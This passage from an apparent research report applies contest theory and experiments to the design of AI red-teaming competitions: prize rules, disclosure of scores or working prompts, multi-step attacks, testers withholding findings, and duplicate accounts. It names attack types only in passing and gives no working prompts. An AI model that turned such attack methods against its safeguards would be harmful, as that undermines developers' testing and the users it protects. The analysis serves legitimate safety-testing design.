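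Sharing the prize in public does not work because it changes incentives only after somebody has succeeded, when the organiser no longer needs the work. It can also make testers wait. With these numbers, a tester whose rival works in the first round does slightly better by skipping that round and waiting to see the result.

Halac and colleagues then let any number of contestants work continuously and stop when they like. In a public winner-takes-all contest, each contestant quits when the probability that the innovation is possible falls to c/(λw), where c is the cost of a day's work, w is the prize, and λ is the chance of success per day if success is possible. With a cost of $100 a day, a prize of $10,000 and a 5% daily chance, this threshold is 20%. Testers who start with a 50% probability that a break is possible reach the threshold after about 28 days of combined work without a success.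 If a break is possible, they find it 75% of the time. Adding testers doesn't change that percentage, because a larger group does the same 28 days of work sooner.

If four testers compete for the same $10,000 with successes hidden and the prize shared, each works for between ten and eleven days. Together they put in about 42 days, and the probability of finding a possible break rises to 88%. Here the extra testers do help, because each is a rival who may already have shown, unknown to the others, that the break can be done. (In other examples, too many testers dilute the shares and the probability falls again.)

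The best rule depends on the size of the prize relative to the cost of the work. If half the prize would not repay a day's work even for a tester who knew that the break was possible, public winner-takes-all is best. If an equal share among all the testers would more than repay the work, hiding successes and sharing the prize is best. For prizes in between, the organiser should say nothing until a certain number of testers have succeeded, then announce the successes and let everyone stop. In the example that number is five, because a fifth of the prize is worth exactly $100 a day.

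Halac and colleagues prove this for contests where an earlier success never earns less than a later one and identical contestants behave identically. They don't claim to have found the best of all possible contests. They also show that when the organiser can choose the size of the prize, a very valuable innovation justifies a prize large enough that hiding successes and sharing the prize is the better design.

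This theoretical model fits red-teaming only partly. Testers do face real uncertainty about some targets. Claude Opus 4.5 withstood every attack on 24 of the 37 tasks in the Gray Swan competition, and a tester who failed at one of those could reasonably wonder whether anyone would succeed. But in the theoretical model, whether anyone can succeed depends on one shared fact, and that rarely holds across different methods. A tester whose role-play attack fails learns little about whether encoded text would work. Halac and colleagues note that if contestants' approaches were unrelated, public winner-takes-all would be best again, because a rival's failure would no longer be discouraging.

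Their organiser also wants only one success. A hidden contest keeps testers working after one of them has found the break, and the organiser pays for duplicate findings. That might suit someone who only needs to know whether a safeguard can fail, but a developer who wants coverage would be paying several people for the same finding, much as in the fourth row of the first table.

### Paying for more than one success

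Organisers often want more than one break. Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Feedback in Contests*, consider an organiser who wants as much work as possible from a fixed prize. The organiser can't observe work, only successes, which arrive at random while people work. Everyone knows that success is possible, and in the basic model each contestant can succeed only once.

In this example, ten testers face the same $10,000 prize, $100 daily cost and 5% daily chance of success. If the first to succeed wins the whole prize and the contest then ends, the organiser gets an average of 20 days of work in total. That work costs the testers $2,000, which leaves them $8,000 in profit. An ideal contest would get $10,000 worth of work, which is 100 days and an average of five successes.

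One contest that achieves this runs in cycles. The organiser tells each tester immediately if they have succeeded, but reveals nothing about rivals until the cycle ends. If anyone has succeeded by then, the contest ends and the successful testers split the prize equally. Otherwise, the organiser announces that nobody has succeeded and starts another cycle. With these numbers, a cycle lasts just under 14 days.

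Rivals' successes must stay secret during the cycle because each one reduces the share that remains. A tester who learned that five others had already succeeded would expect about $83 from another day's work, less than it costs. But the organiser should not hide a tester's own success. Someone who has worked for weeks without feedback begins to suspect that they have already succeeded and that further work is pointless, so the organiser would have to offer more to keep them going. Ely and colleagues prove that to get the most work possible, an organiser must tell contestants of their own successes immediately.

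The same is not true of secrecy about rivals. Ely and colleagues also look for the contest that gets the most work in the shortest time. In our example, that contest pays $2,000 to each of the first five testers to succeed. A tester who sees four rivals succeed still has $2,000 to gain, so it makes no difference whether the organiser reveals their successes.

An $11,000 prize would cover five and a half payments of $2,000, so after the fifth success the contest would start a countdown long enough to give a sixth success a 50% chance of arriving. If a sixth tester succeeded in time, that tester would get $2,000 and the first five would divide the remaining $9,000. Netflix used a broadly similar countdown in its $1 million contest for a better recommendation algorithm, which stayed open for 30 days after the first team reached the target.

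For most of the designs in this section, then, a good disclosure policy depends on the prize rule. But fixed payments for a limited number of successes have the advantage of making the disclosure policy irrelevant, at least when testers learn only that rivals succeeded and not how.

The model no longer holds once testers learn how a rival succeeded, because it assumes that every success takes the same expected amount of work, 20 days in the example, whatever rivals have done. If the organiser published the first working prompt, four other testers could copy it that afternoon and collect $8,000 for a failure the organiser already knew about. Even the cyclical contest is vulnerable, because testers can prove a success to rivals with a working prompt, which anyone can check by running it. Ely and colleagues warn that testers must not be able to prove their successes, since they would use the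 proof to discourage rivals.

The ideal contest also leaves testers with no expected profit, so they are only just willing to work. To attract them in practice, an organiser would have to pay somewhat more than the model's minimum.

### Scores that reveal nothing about method

An organiser who fears copying might publish scores and keep the attacks secret. Knowing how testers search when they see neither helps show what publishing the scores could add.

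In *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026), each player pays for one random draw after another, decides when to stop, and submits one draw. The highest submission wins. A draw can represent one attack, scored by how severe a failure it causes. Players never see each other's draws. If they can draw as often as they like, each stops at the first draw in the top fraction Nc/W of all possible draws, where N is the number of players, c is the cost of a draw, and W is the prize.

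With ten testers, a $10,000 prize and attacks that cost $100 each to develop, every tester stops at the first attack that scores in the top 10%, which takes ten attacks on average. With twenty testers, each stops at the first attack in the top 20%, which takes five on average. Either way, the testers develop 100 attacks in total on average, at a cost equal to the prize. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that this holds for any distribution of scores.

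As in Hinnosaar's contest, the testers' total spending will not exceed the prize, and here it reaches that limit even without disclosure. Disclosure could make the same hundred attacks better aimed or more varied, but it couldn't increase their number.

Testers who have only a few tries each stay below the limit and keep some profit. If tries are also cheap, an extra rival makes every tester hold out for a better result, at least until there are many rivals. Ozdenoren and Erkurt point out that Taylor, in an influential 1995 model of research tournaments, wrongly concluded that more rivals always make contestants accept weaker results.

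Draws in their model are independent, so a tester's hundredth attack is no better informed than the first. This assumption is reasonable for an automated system that samples prompts from a fixed generator, but not for a person who studies the AI's refusals and adjusts.

In the 2019 conference paper *Temporal Information Design in Contests*, Levy, Sarne and Aumann study contests in which the organiser can reveal results as they come in. In their simplest model, contestants decide only whether to take part. Each one who does pays a fixed cost and gets a result of random quality. The organiser wants to maximise the quality of the best result minus the prize.

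Their main example has three contestants. Scaled up, the prize is $600, entry costs $400, and a result is worth between $0 and $1,000 to the organiser, with every value equally likely. If the three must decide without seeing any results, each is wary of facing the other two and enters with probability 38%. Nobody enters 24% of the time, and the organiser loses about $17 on average. If they decide in turn and see earlier results, the first always enters, and the others enter only if the best result so far is worth less than $333. The organiser then gains about $51 on average.

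Disclosure helps here because contestants can see when entering is still worthwhile. It isn't needed when entry is cheap, because they enter anyway. If entry costs $100, all three enter without disclosure and the organiser makes $150. With disclosure, a strong early result would sometimes deter the second or third contestant, and the organiser would make about $148.

Levy and colleagues find that hiding all results is best when an attempt costs less than $220 or more than $520. Between $250 and $520, it is best to reveal each result. Between $220 and $250, it is best to let two contestants enter without seeing each other's results, then show both results to the third. The exact figures are specific to this example, but the comparison suggests that live scores are most useful when an attempt is a large commitment, such as a week of an expert team's time, and do little when an attempt means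 typing another prompt.

Levy and colleagues give a second example, a Tullock contest with uncertain costs, as evidence against Hinnosaar's finding that full disclosure of effort is best. This example should carry little weight because they report a profit of 4.114 for the organiser, but the prize in the example could yield at most about 3.24 if contestants at least break even.

Both of these models treat the quality of an entry as luck, so a later contestant who sees an excellent result learns that it will be hard to beat but not how to beat it. The models therefore apply only to leaderboards whose scores reveal nothing about the method.

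### Attacks that take several steps

The three-step attack at the start of this section needs testers who build on each other's progress. *Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, comes closest to modelling this. In its model, two contestants must each complete two stages. Nobody knows whether the first stage is possible, but if it is, the second is too. Contestants discount the future, so the organiser cares about both whether and how soon the work is finished.

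News that a rival has passed the first stage has both an encouragement effect and a competition effect on the person behind. Bimpikis and colleagues find that a large enough final prize keeps that person in the race once they know the stage can be passed.

A live leaderboard can discourage testers while it is still empty, because it shows them that their rivals haven't succeeded either. Suppose that two testers both start with a 50% belief that the first stage is possible, and that each has a 5% chance a day of passing it if it is. After 20 days without success, a tester who can see the leaderboard puts the probability that the stage is possible at 12%, compared with 27% for a tester who can't, provided the second stage is slow enough that neither expects the contest to be over yet.

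Bimpikis and colleagues compare the leaderboard with a contest that has the same expected spending on prizes but reveals no progress and pays a single grand prize at the end. Someone is more likely to finish in the grand-prize contest, but when someone does, it takes longer on average, because one contestant may have given up without knowing that the other had already shown the first stage to be possible.

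A silent period combines the advantages of both. The organiser reveals nothing until a fixed date, then announces any progress so far and reports further progress as it happens. Contestants who pass the first stage before that date earn an intermediate award, which they split if both pass. If the date is set correctly, both contestants work until then. They stop if there is no progress to announce, and otherwise both continue to the end.

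This always beats the live leaderboard when expected spending is equal and the final prize is just large enough to keep the trailing contestant in the race. Bimpikis and colleagues also show that it beats the single grand prize if the second stage takes very long and the first looks unlikely enough at the outset. Both results are for two contestants, and the organiser has to know roughly how hard each stage is to choose the date.

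News of progress also affects the leader. In *Chasing Contests*, the leader has already completed one of two stages and tends to put off the second. Announcing the pursuer's first breakthrough would spur the leader into action, so the pursuer never gives up sooner if the organiser hides it. But an organiser may want to spur the leader. In the numerical examples, the leader starts work earlier under public disclosure unless the deadline is very short.

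In both models, however, the person who is behind learns only that a stage is possible and still has to complete it alone. A red-teaming organiser who published the working first step would move everyone to the second stage at once. In the twelve-tester example, this kind of sharing raised the chance of a complete attack from zero to 61%.

Disclosing the content of step one would also eliminate the first tester's lead. If only the finished attack earned a prize, the tester who found step one would have helped eleven rivals and gained nothing. In Bimpikis and colleagues' design, the intermediate award gets people to reveal progress they could otherwise keep to themselves. Content disclosure makes such an award more important, because the tester gives away the step itself as well as the news that it has been found. The award would have to be worth at least as much as the head start.

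## Theory: testers who wait, withhold or work together

Most of the models so far fix when testers arrive and assume that each tester acts alone. Real testers can wait until the last day, withhold a finding or team up with a rival, and the disclosure policy affects how much they gain by doing so.

### Choosing when to enter

In the all-pay model of Deng and colleagues, later testers earn more than earlier ones. This result compares positions within one fixed order. A tester who moves to a different position changes the order for everybody, so showing that every tester would choose to go last needs a separate proof.

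Deng and colleagues therefore add a stage before the contest. Each tester commits to one of several dates without knowing their own ability or which dates the others will choose. The organiser then announces how many testers chose each date, the testers learn their own abilities, and the contest runs as before. Here are one tester's expected winnings, after costs, with two testers, two dates, a $10,000 prize and uniformly distributed abilities.

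| | Rival enters early | Rival enters late |
|---|---|---|
| Tester enters early | $2,500 | $0 |
| Tester enters late | $10,000 | $2,500 |

If both testers choose the same date, neither sees the other's effort and each expects $2,500. If they choose different dates, the early tester does best by making no effort, and the late one wins the prize without effort. So entering late is better whatever the rival does.

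The same reasoning applies to any number of testers and dates. Deng and colleagues show that, at almost every level of ability, testers in the first group win less often than they would in a simultaneous contest, and testers in the last group win more often. The first date is therefore always a worse choice than the last. Once nobody will choose the first date, the second becomes the earliest, and nobody will choose it either, for the same reason. This continues until only the last date is left. The result also holds if losers pay only part of their costs.

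There would then be no early attempts to reveal. Total effort would not usually fall, because in this theoretical model simultaneous contests tend to produce the most effort. But a developer who hoped to repair the AI model during the contest would receive every attack on the last day.

In a Tullock contest, by contrast, testers want to go first. Suppose three identical testers can each enter early or late, and the organiser announces the early effort before anyone enters late. With a $10,000 prize, Hinnosaar's equations give these expected winnings for one tester.

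| What the other two do | Tester enters early | Tester enters late |
|---|---|---|
| Both enter late | $1,250 | $1,111 |
| One enters early, one late | $938 | $625 |
| Both enter early | $1,111 | $625 |

All three enter early, so again none of them sees the others' effort. Total effort is 0.667. If the organiser had controlled the order, a single announcement could have raised it to 0.75. The two models' predictions differ on almost everything else, but in both examples the contest becomes simultaneous when contestants choose their own timing. An organiser who wants the extra effort that Hinnosaar predicts would have to set the order of entry, perhaps by inviting expert teams in turn.

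Both calculations assume that a tester works and submits on the same date. In a three-week competition, a tester can work from the first day and submit on the last. Such waiting leads to a rush of late submissions, and the early record makes the model look more robust than the testers know it to be.

### Contests that pay for speed

The timing theorem assigns no value to an early result, but if the whole prize goes to whoever breaks the model first, a tester who waits runs a large risk of losing it. A rival who works alone with a 5% daily chance of success has about a 40% chance of taking the prize within ten days. Under score disclosure, a tester who waits learns only whether the prize is still unclaimed, and if it is, the model looks harder to break than before.

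A first-break prize gives testers a good reason not to wait for that break. The incentive is weaker when there are many tasks and the organiser publishes working prompts, because a tester can let others claim the easy tasks and then use their methods on the rest. A bonus for merely entering early would not help either. In the two-tester all-pay example with a $5,000 bonus, there is an equilibrium in which one tester enters early, does nothing and keeps the bonus, while the other takes the prize without effort.

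Testers may also wait because they procrastinate. The leader in *Chasing Contests* is present-biased, meaning that effort today weighs more heavily than the same effort later. The paper proposes disclosing the pursuer's progress to influence such a leader without handicapping anyone.

Some contests pay each entrant for improving on what is already public. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) discusses one such machine-learning contest that Abernethy and Frongillo proposed. The organiser posts a starting model, and participants take turns replacing it with a better one. At the end, the organiser draws a test example and pays each participant according to how much their replacement reduced the error on it.

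Whether testers reveal their knowledge early depends on whether it overlaps or is more useful combined. Suppose an organiser pays $100 for each new failure and publishes every attack. Alice's attack exposes failures 1 to 6, and Bob's exposes failures 4 to 9. Whoever submits first earns $600 and the other earns $300, so both hurry. Now suppose each attack exposes only one failure on its own, but the two combined expose ten in total. The first to submit earns $100, and the second can then combine the attacks and earn $900, so both would rather wait.

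Chen and Waggoner call the kind of information in the first case substitutes and the kind in the second case complements. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) gives a short version in which Alice has the first and third turns and Bob has the second. With substitutes, Alice reveals what she knows on her first turn, whereas with complements she says nothing until Bob has used his only turn.

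Chen and Waggoner prove that when participants' information is substitutes in a strict sense, they reveal it immediately in every equilibrium, for any number of participants and any order of turns. When the information is complements in the corresponding sense, they delay as long as possible. Chen and Waggoner also ask whether an organiser can always choose a payment rule that makes people's information substitutes, and their answer is mostly no.

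This is a problem for AI testing because the steps of a multi-step attack are complements. Paying testers for improvement will bring in overlapping attacks quickly, but it will also encourage testers to hold back the pieces most useful to others.

### Holding back a partial finding

Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2016), in *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, calculate how large an intermediate award must be before people would rather publish a first step than keep the head start it gives them. In their model, a project consists of steps, and the first person to publish a solution to each step wins an award. People choose when to publish, and can start the next step in secret.

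In their two-step example, two equally able testers compete, and the first step takes half as long as the second on average. Suppose one tester has just found step one. Publishing it wins the intermediate award for certain, and both testers then have an equal chance at the final award. Keeping it secret lets the tester start on step two alone. But because step one is quick, the rival has a 2/3 chance of finding and publishing step one before the tester finishes step two.

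Secrecy therefore raises a tester's chance of winning the final award from 1/2 to 2/3, but creates a 2/3 chance of losing the intermediate award. If the final award is $8,000, the head start is worth a sixth of that, or $1,333. The expected loss is also $1,333 when the intermediate award is $2,000. Both testers publish immediately if the intermediate award is higher than that and keep quiet if it is lower.

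With more testers, a smaller award is enough to encourage publication, because somebody will soon catch up with anyone who withholds a step. Banerjee and colleagues show that in a project with a fixed sequence of steps, the award required depends on the ablest person's share of everyone's combined ability. With ten equal testers and the same two steps, $400 is enough to make publishing each tester's best choice if the others publish. But nine of the ten could agree to share step one only among themselves, and the intermediate award would have to be $3,600 to ensure that no such group gains. Paying for each step in proportion to the time it normally takes would set that award at $4,000, which is enough to prevent any possible group from gaining this way.

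Sharing can save testers a lot of time. If an attack has ten steps and each takes one tester a day on average, ten testers who publish every step finish in about one day. If they work separately, the fastest takes nearly six days.

Red-teaming organisers would struggle to apply this rule because they would have to know the steps and their relative difficulty beforehand. Most attacks can be broken into a sequence of steps only in hindsight. Sharing also reduces coverage, because when several steps are open at once, everyone in Banerjee and colleagues' sharing equilibrium works on the same one.

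Publishing partial results can also reduce participation. In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016), two scientists, Daniela and Elton, must pay to take part in each of two stages. If they publish the first stage, Elton leaves after it and Daniela does the second alone. If they don't publish, taking part means paying for both stages, and both scientists work on both. In this example, having two people on the harder stage is worth more than the time lost by not sharing.

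A tester can also withhold part of a successful attack. Suppose an organiser pays $100 for the first break on each of 20 tasks and publishes every working prompt immediately. One tester has a template that can break all 20. Submitting it for one task earns $100 but reveals the template to nine rivals. If all ten testers are equally fast, the tester can then expect a tenth of the remaining $1,900, for a total of $290. Preparing all 20 versions in private and submitting them together earns $2,000. This is better even with an 85% chance that someone else will find the template first and claim everything.

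The tester might instead submit a narrow attack that works on one task and gives no hint of the template. If the prize depends only on whether an attack succeeds, a stronger version earns nothing extra and reveals more of the template. The organiser then has a list of weak attacks and doesn't know that one method produced them.

Two changes would help. The organiser could rerun each attack on other tasks and models and pay more for those that work widely. It could also delay publication until the end of the round, so that testers who submit early don't give their template to rivals. Later testers wouldn't see the idea until then, but the developer would have it from the first day.

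### Two testers who act as one

If two of the three testers in Hinnosaar's example agree to split any prize, their combined payoff is their share of total effort minus the cost of their own effort. A single tester's payoff has the same formula, so the contest now has two sides. Each side puts in 0.25, for a total of 0.5.

Total effort is the same whichever two testers work together and whatever the organiser reveals. The least obvious case is when the outsider moves between the two partners. If the outsider puts in an effort of x, the last partner brings total effort up to √x. The outsider's expected payoff is √x − x, which is highest at x = 0.25, and the pair's combined effort is also 0.25.

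| What the organiser reveals | Who joins | Total effort if all act alone | Total effort with the pair | Pair's expected winnings if apart | Pair's expected winnings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any two | 0.667 | 0.5 | $2,222 | $2,500 |
| Every effort | First and second | 0.789 | 0.5 | $1,667 | $2,500 |
| Every effort | First and third | 0.789 | 0.5 | $1,409 | $2,500 |
| Every effort | Second and third | 0.789 | 0.5 | $1,151 | $2,500 |

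When two testers work together, full disclosure no longer raises total effort. It also gives testers more reason to join, because those who act separately earn less under full disclosure. Joining raises a pair's winnings by 12.5% when the organiser reveals nothing, and more than doubles them for the second and third testers when the organiser reveals every effort.

Testers have reasons both to avoid such pacts and to break them. The outsider expects $2,500 while each partner expects $1,250, so all three would prefer to be the one left out. And if the winner could keep the prize, a partner who secretly did more work than agreed would expect about $1,500. The pact therefore needs trust or a contract, unless one person or company controls both testers.

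The loss of effort from teaming up also shrinks as the number of testers grows. If all 464 people in the Gray Swan competition were identical and worked in pairs, total effort in the simultaneous model would fall from 99.8% of the maximum to 99.6%. Lost effort is therefore a good reason to prevent pacts among three invited firms, but a weak reason to ban teams from a public competition.

### The case for teams

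Teams can complete attacks that separate testers can't. In the earlier example, none of the twelve testers could complete the three-step attack alone. If they form three teams of four and share steps within each team, at least one team completes it 14% of the time. This rises to 31% with two teams of six, and to 61% when all twelve share.

Small teams prevent less duplicated work than large ones. If ten testers each pick one of ten attack families blindly, they find 6.5 failures on average. If they work in pairs and partners choose different families, they find only 6.7, because most of the duplication is between teams. Two teams of five whose members all choose different families from their teammates find 7.5.

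Team members may also leave the work to each other. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2025), in *Entry and disclosure in group contests*, study groups whose result depends only on their best member's effort. The group with the highest result wins, and everyone who joined it gets the full benefit of winning, whether they worked or not. People differ in how much they value winning, and they first decide whether to enter. The organiser's disclosure covers who has entered and how much they value the prize, but not earlier attempts, so it is closer to publishing team profiles than publishing attacks.

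The table applies their formulas to a case where everyone enters and values of winning are uniform between 0 and 1. It adds up the best effort on each side.

| Who competes | Nothing revealed | Revealed within each team | Revealed to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two individuals | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| Two teams of two | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.467 |

Revealing this information always reduces effort when individuals compete, but always increases it within teams, because members who know each other's motivation can let the most motivated one do the work. The model assumes that they manage to agree on this. Without that knowledge, each member does a little less in the hope that a partner will do more, and the weaker partner's work is wasted.

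Revealing everything to everyone keeps this benefit but also tells the weaker team that it is behind, and it may then do nothing. However, full disclosure also leads more people to enter, unless everyone would have entered anyway. Boosey and colleagues find that it produces more effort than no disclosure if teams are large enough and highly motivated people are common enough. It produces more effort than disclosure within teams in some cases but not in others.

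Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Disclosure and Temporal Refinement in Multi-Battle Team Contests*, study the disclosure of results between two teams that meet in an odd number of one-on-one matches. The team that wins the most matches takes the prize, and the teams play every match even if one side has already won. In AI testing, each match could use a different target model, with one member from each team trying to produce the more severe break.

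Revealing earlier results does not change the players' average effort. In Chen and colleagues' three-match example, each side wins one of the first two matches half the time. If the third pair of players don't know the score, they compete for a match with a 50% chance of mattering. If they know it, they compete twice as hard when the score is tied and make no effort when it isn't, so their average effort is the same.

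The teams' total output can still change. If output grows with the square root of effort, so that each extra hour achieves less, the total falls from 2.468 when the teams play all three matches at once to 2.240 when they play in sequence and know each result. If output grows with the square of effort, the total rises from 0.510 to 0.667. If output is proportional to effort, the total stays at 1.375.

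Matches with no effort are a problem for a developer who wants all three models tested. Revealing the results before the third match leaves the third model untested half the time, whichever of these relationships between effort and output holds.

### Private sharing and duplicate accounts

Chen and colleagues assume that contestants cannot communicate privately. Online competitions can forbid private communication but have trouble preventing it, and undisclosed sharing creates problems that registered teams do not.

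In a version of the three-step attack contest that officially reveals nothing, six of the twelve testers share their steps in a private chat and the other six follow the rules. The six who share complete the attack 17% of the time, and the others never do. Testers then rank higher for being in the chat. The organiser also overestimates how easy the model's failure is to find, because six submissions of the same break look like six independent discoveries.

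Official secrecy can therefore make a ranking less fair than publishing everything would, because it leaves honest testers with less information than dishonest ones. The organiser could instead allow registered teams and treat each as one entrant.

A tester with duplicate accounts can act as a coalition without having to trust anyone else. They see the private feedback that each account receives, and three accounts give them three times the allowed number of submissions. Duplicate accounts also undermine some of the prize rules in the previous section. If the organiser pays $2,000 to each of the first five testers to succeed, one person with five accounts could collect all $10,000 for a single break. If four successful testers split a prize equally, one of them could raise their share from a quarter to two fifths by entering the same break from a second account.

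Identity checks can reduce this among people, but they do not show whether automated testers are working separately. An organiser who counts automated testers as independent has to announce that they are isolated and also test whether they are.

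## Experiments on effort and innovation contests

Hinnosaar's model predicts that three contestants will invest 18% more in total if each can see what the earlier ones invested. When students played the same contest in a laboratory, those who could see every earlier investment put in 19% less than those who saw none.

### Visible effort in the laboratory

For *Contests with sequential moves*, Arthur Nelson and Dmitry Ryvkin recruited 333 students at Florida State University and had them compete in groups of three. Each round was a Tullock contest in which each student received 240 points, could invest any number of them for a chance to win 240 more, and kept the rest. Each student played 25 rounds in changing groups, always under the same disclosure policy and in the same position in the order. One randomly chosen round counted for money, at $1 per 20 points.

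| What players saw | Predicted total investment | Average over all rounds | Average over the last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 160 | 255 | 240 |
| The first investment, seen by both later players | 180 | 231 | 210 |
| The first two investments, seen by the third player | 180 | 220 | 197 |
| Every earlier investment | 189 | 206 | 182 |

Total investment fell as disclosure increased, when it should have risen. Students who saw no earlier investments put in slightly more between them than the prize was worth, so on average they would have done better by keeping their points. Overinvestment is common in contest experiments, and a usual explanation is that people enjoy winning as well as wanting the money.

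The downward trend is clearest once players have experience. In the last five rounds, a trend this strong would arise by chance about 1% of the time (p = 0.011), compared with 7% over all 25 rounds. The differences between individual policies are less certain, because only two of the six pairwise comparisons are statistically significant, both in later rounds and both involving the students who saw nothing. Nelson and Ryvkin took the data for two of the four policies from an earlier experiment by Nelson, so differences between the two sets of students may account for part of the result.

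Hinnosaar's prediction depends on early contestants investing heavily and later ones investing less. In the last five rounds under full disclosure, the first player should have invested 86 points, the second 63 and the third 40. They actually invested 60, 53 and 69.

Nelson and Ryvkin's explanation is that later players tended to match earlier investments. A later player who sees a large investment can expect to earn more by investing less, but doing so would help the earlier player even more. Someone who dislikes falling behind, or who thinks the earlier player was too greedy, may prefer to match. Over many rounds, first players learn that large investments don't deter later players, and they stop making them.

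The second half of this explanation has good support. Nelson and Ryvkin used the first 20 rounds to estimate how later players responded to earlier investments, and then calculated the best investment for a first player who enjoyed winning. Under full disclosure it was 68 points, not significantly different from the 60 that first players invested in the last five rounds. The first players had therefore probably adjusted to the people they were playing against, rather than failed to think ahead.

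It is less clear that fairness motivated later players. Earlier investments explained less than 3% of the variation in their responses. In the last five rounds under full disclosure, the first two players together invested an average of 113 points. A third player who cared only about money should then have invested about 52 points. Nelson and Ryvkin estimate from the students who saw no earlier investments that players valued winning at an extra 120 points, and a third player who valued it that much should have invested about 89. Third players actually invested 69 on average, which is between the two predictions, so they may simply have wanted to win.

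Sequential moves do not always have this effect. Nelson and Ryvkin cite a two-player experiment by Fonseca in which the order of moves made no difference, as theory predicts for two equal players. They also cite experiments in which two firms chose how much to produce. First movers were again cautious, and second movers retaliated, but total output was still higher when the firms moved in sequence.

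The closest equivalent in AI testing is a contest that shows only a running count of attempts. In theory, the count should raise effort slightly if success depends mostly on trying many things, but this experiment suggests that the count could just as easily lower effort. We may not learn much about professional red-teamers from students competing in groups of three for $12 prizes. The students also had no methods to learn from each other.

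### Publishing code during a contest

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran a two-week programming contest on the platform TopCoder in which contestants did have something to learn from each other. The problem, which came from Harvard Medical School, was to write a program that identified the gene segments making up each of 100,000 genetic sequences. An automated system scored every submission on accuracy and speed.

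In total, 733 people from 69 countries signed up. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked them by their TopCoder skill ratings and randomly assigned one person from each successive set of three to each of three groups, so that the groups had similar abilities. In the first group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the contest ended. In the second, every submission appeared at once in a public list with its author, time and score, and anyone in the group could read the code. The third group followed the first group's rules for one week and the second group's for the next. All three groups could see scores and rankings throughout, so the experiment tests the effect of revealing code in addition to scores.

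| | Code hidden until the end | Code public from week two | Code public at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Times someone opened another person's code | 0 | 654 | 1,359 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
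| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Participation was lower when code was public, with 33 people submitting instead of 46. Boudreau and Lakhani call the difference significant, but a standard test on those two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.11, which is weak evidence. They report that adjusting for skill makes the estimate more precise. More than 40 people in the open group read other contestants' code but never submitted their own. Some may have just been curious, and some may have decided after reading it that they had no chance.

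**Effort** was lower in the open group among those who did take part. They made three submissions each, compared with seven in the closed group. This gap probably overstates the difference in work, because contestants who could read others' scored programs had less need to submit their own experiments. They may also have submitted less often to keep their ideas private. In a survey that 60% of participants answered, the open group reported working an average of 10.0 hours, 29% less than the closed group's 14.1.

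The prizes may explain part of this fall. Each group had $1,000 a week in prize money. In the closed group, the five highest scorers shared all of it, with $500 for first place. In the open group, the five highest scorers shared half, with $250 for first place, and the rest went to the people whose earlier code the winners had used. Contestants in the open group may therefore have worked less both because winning paid less and because rivals could copy them. An organiser who pays for reusable ideas from a fixed budget would also have less money for the winners, which may reduce effort.

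Boudreau and Lakhani divided the second half of the money by asking contestants to name the earlier submissions they had drawn on and estimate how much each had contributed. Giving credit cost winners nothing, so they had no reason to hide what they had borrowed. A red-teaming organiser could use the same rule to pay for partial findings without knowing the steps of an attack in advance. But the rule also lets a winner direct money to friends.

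In the open group, 30 of the 33 participants read other people's code, opening 34 submissions each on average. They looked most often at early and high-scoring programs, and did about four-fifths of the reading in the first week.

The open group's top score was 100, against 71 in the closed group, even though fewer people took part and they did less work. If the people who answered the survey were typical, the open group worked about 330 hours in total and the closed group about 650. The open group's advantage was concentrated among the leaders, and its median score was slightly lower than the closed group's. Scores in the open group mostly rose together over the two weeks as people improved on each other's programs. In the closed group, individuals' scores went up and down with little relation to anyone else's.

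### Whether contestants tried fewer approaches

Boudreau and Lakhani hired three experts to check which of ten basic techniques each program used, and counted every distinct combination as an approach. The closed group tried 27 approaches and the open group 19. The open group submitted a third as many programs, and fewer submissions usually mean fewer approaches, so this difference alone does not show that reading other people's code narrowed the search. Per hundred submissions, the open group tried 19 approaches and the closed group only 8, but this comparison favors the open group because new approaches become rarer as submissions accumulate.

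How evenly the submissions were spread across approaches is a better guide to convergence, since it depends much less on the number of submissions. By the measure Boudreau and Lakhani use, submissions were about as concentrated as if they had been divided equally among ten approaches in the closed group, and among fewer than seven in the open group. This is reasonable evidence that contestants in the open group converged.

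Boudreau and Lakhani also ranked the approaches by the highest score anyone achieved with each, and found that every submission in the open group used one from the top half. Contestants may have read enough code to recognise and avoid the weak approaches. But an approach can also rank highly because many people in the open group improved it, and the ranking cannot distinguish between these explanations.

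The group that published code after a week produced the most interesting result for an organiser who wants both variety and strong individual attacks. It had 43 participants and 25 approaches, compared with 46 and 27 in the closed group, and its best score was 83. The delay seems to have preserved most of the variety while allowing some improvement through reuse.

All these comparisons use one group per policy. Members of an open group influence one another, so hundreds of members do not provide hundreds of independent tests. A single excellent program in the first few days could raise everyone's scores and draw everyone to the same approach. Boudreau and Lakhani accepted this limitation because they wanted groups large enough to resemble a real community of innovators. An organiser with 464 active testers could instead form ten groups of about 46 and assign five to each policy, which would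 show how much results vary between groups with the same rules.

Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that open contests generally produce better solutions. They expect openness to work best when people already know which approach is most promising and only need to refine it. If nobody knows, early disclosure may lead the whole group to settle on an inferior approach.

### One strong entry at the start

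A visible solution can also show later contestants that the prize will be hard to win. Liu, Yang and colleagues (*Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions*, 2014) tested this on Taskcn, the Chinese crowdsourcing site that usually shows earlier submissions. In June 2009 they posted 120 translation tasks, each open for a week with one prize of either 100 or 300 yuan (about $15 or $44). On 80 of these tasks, they posed as an ordinary user and submitted an excellent translation early. Raters who did not know the experiment's purpose judged the planted translations about as good as the eventual winners.

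The tasks attracted 3,671 submissions, but 3,138 of them were machine translations or copies. The planted translation had no clear effect on the total number of submissions, and it apparently did not deter people who pasted in machine output, even though they could not beat it.

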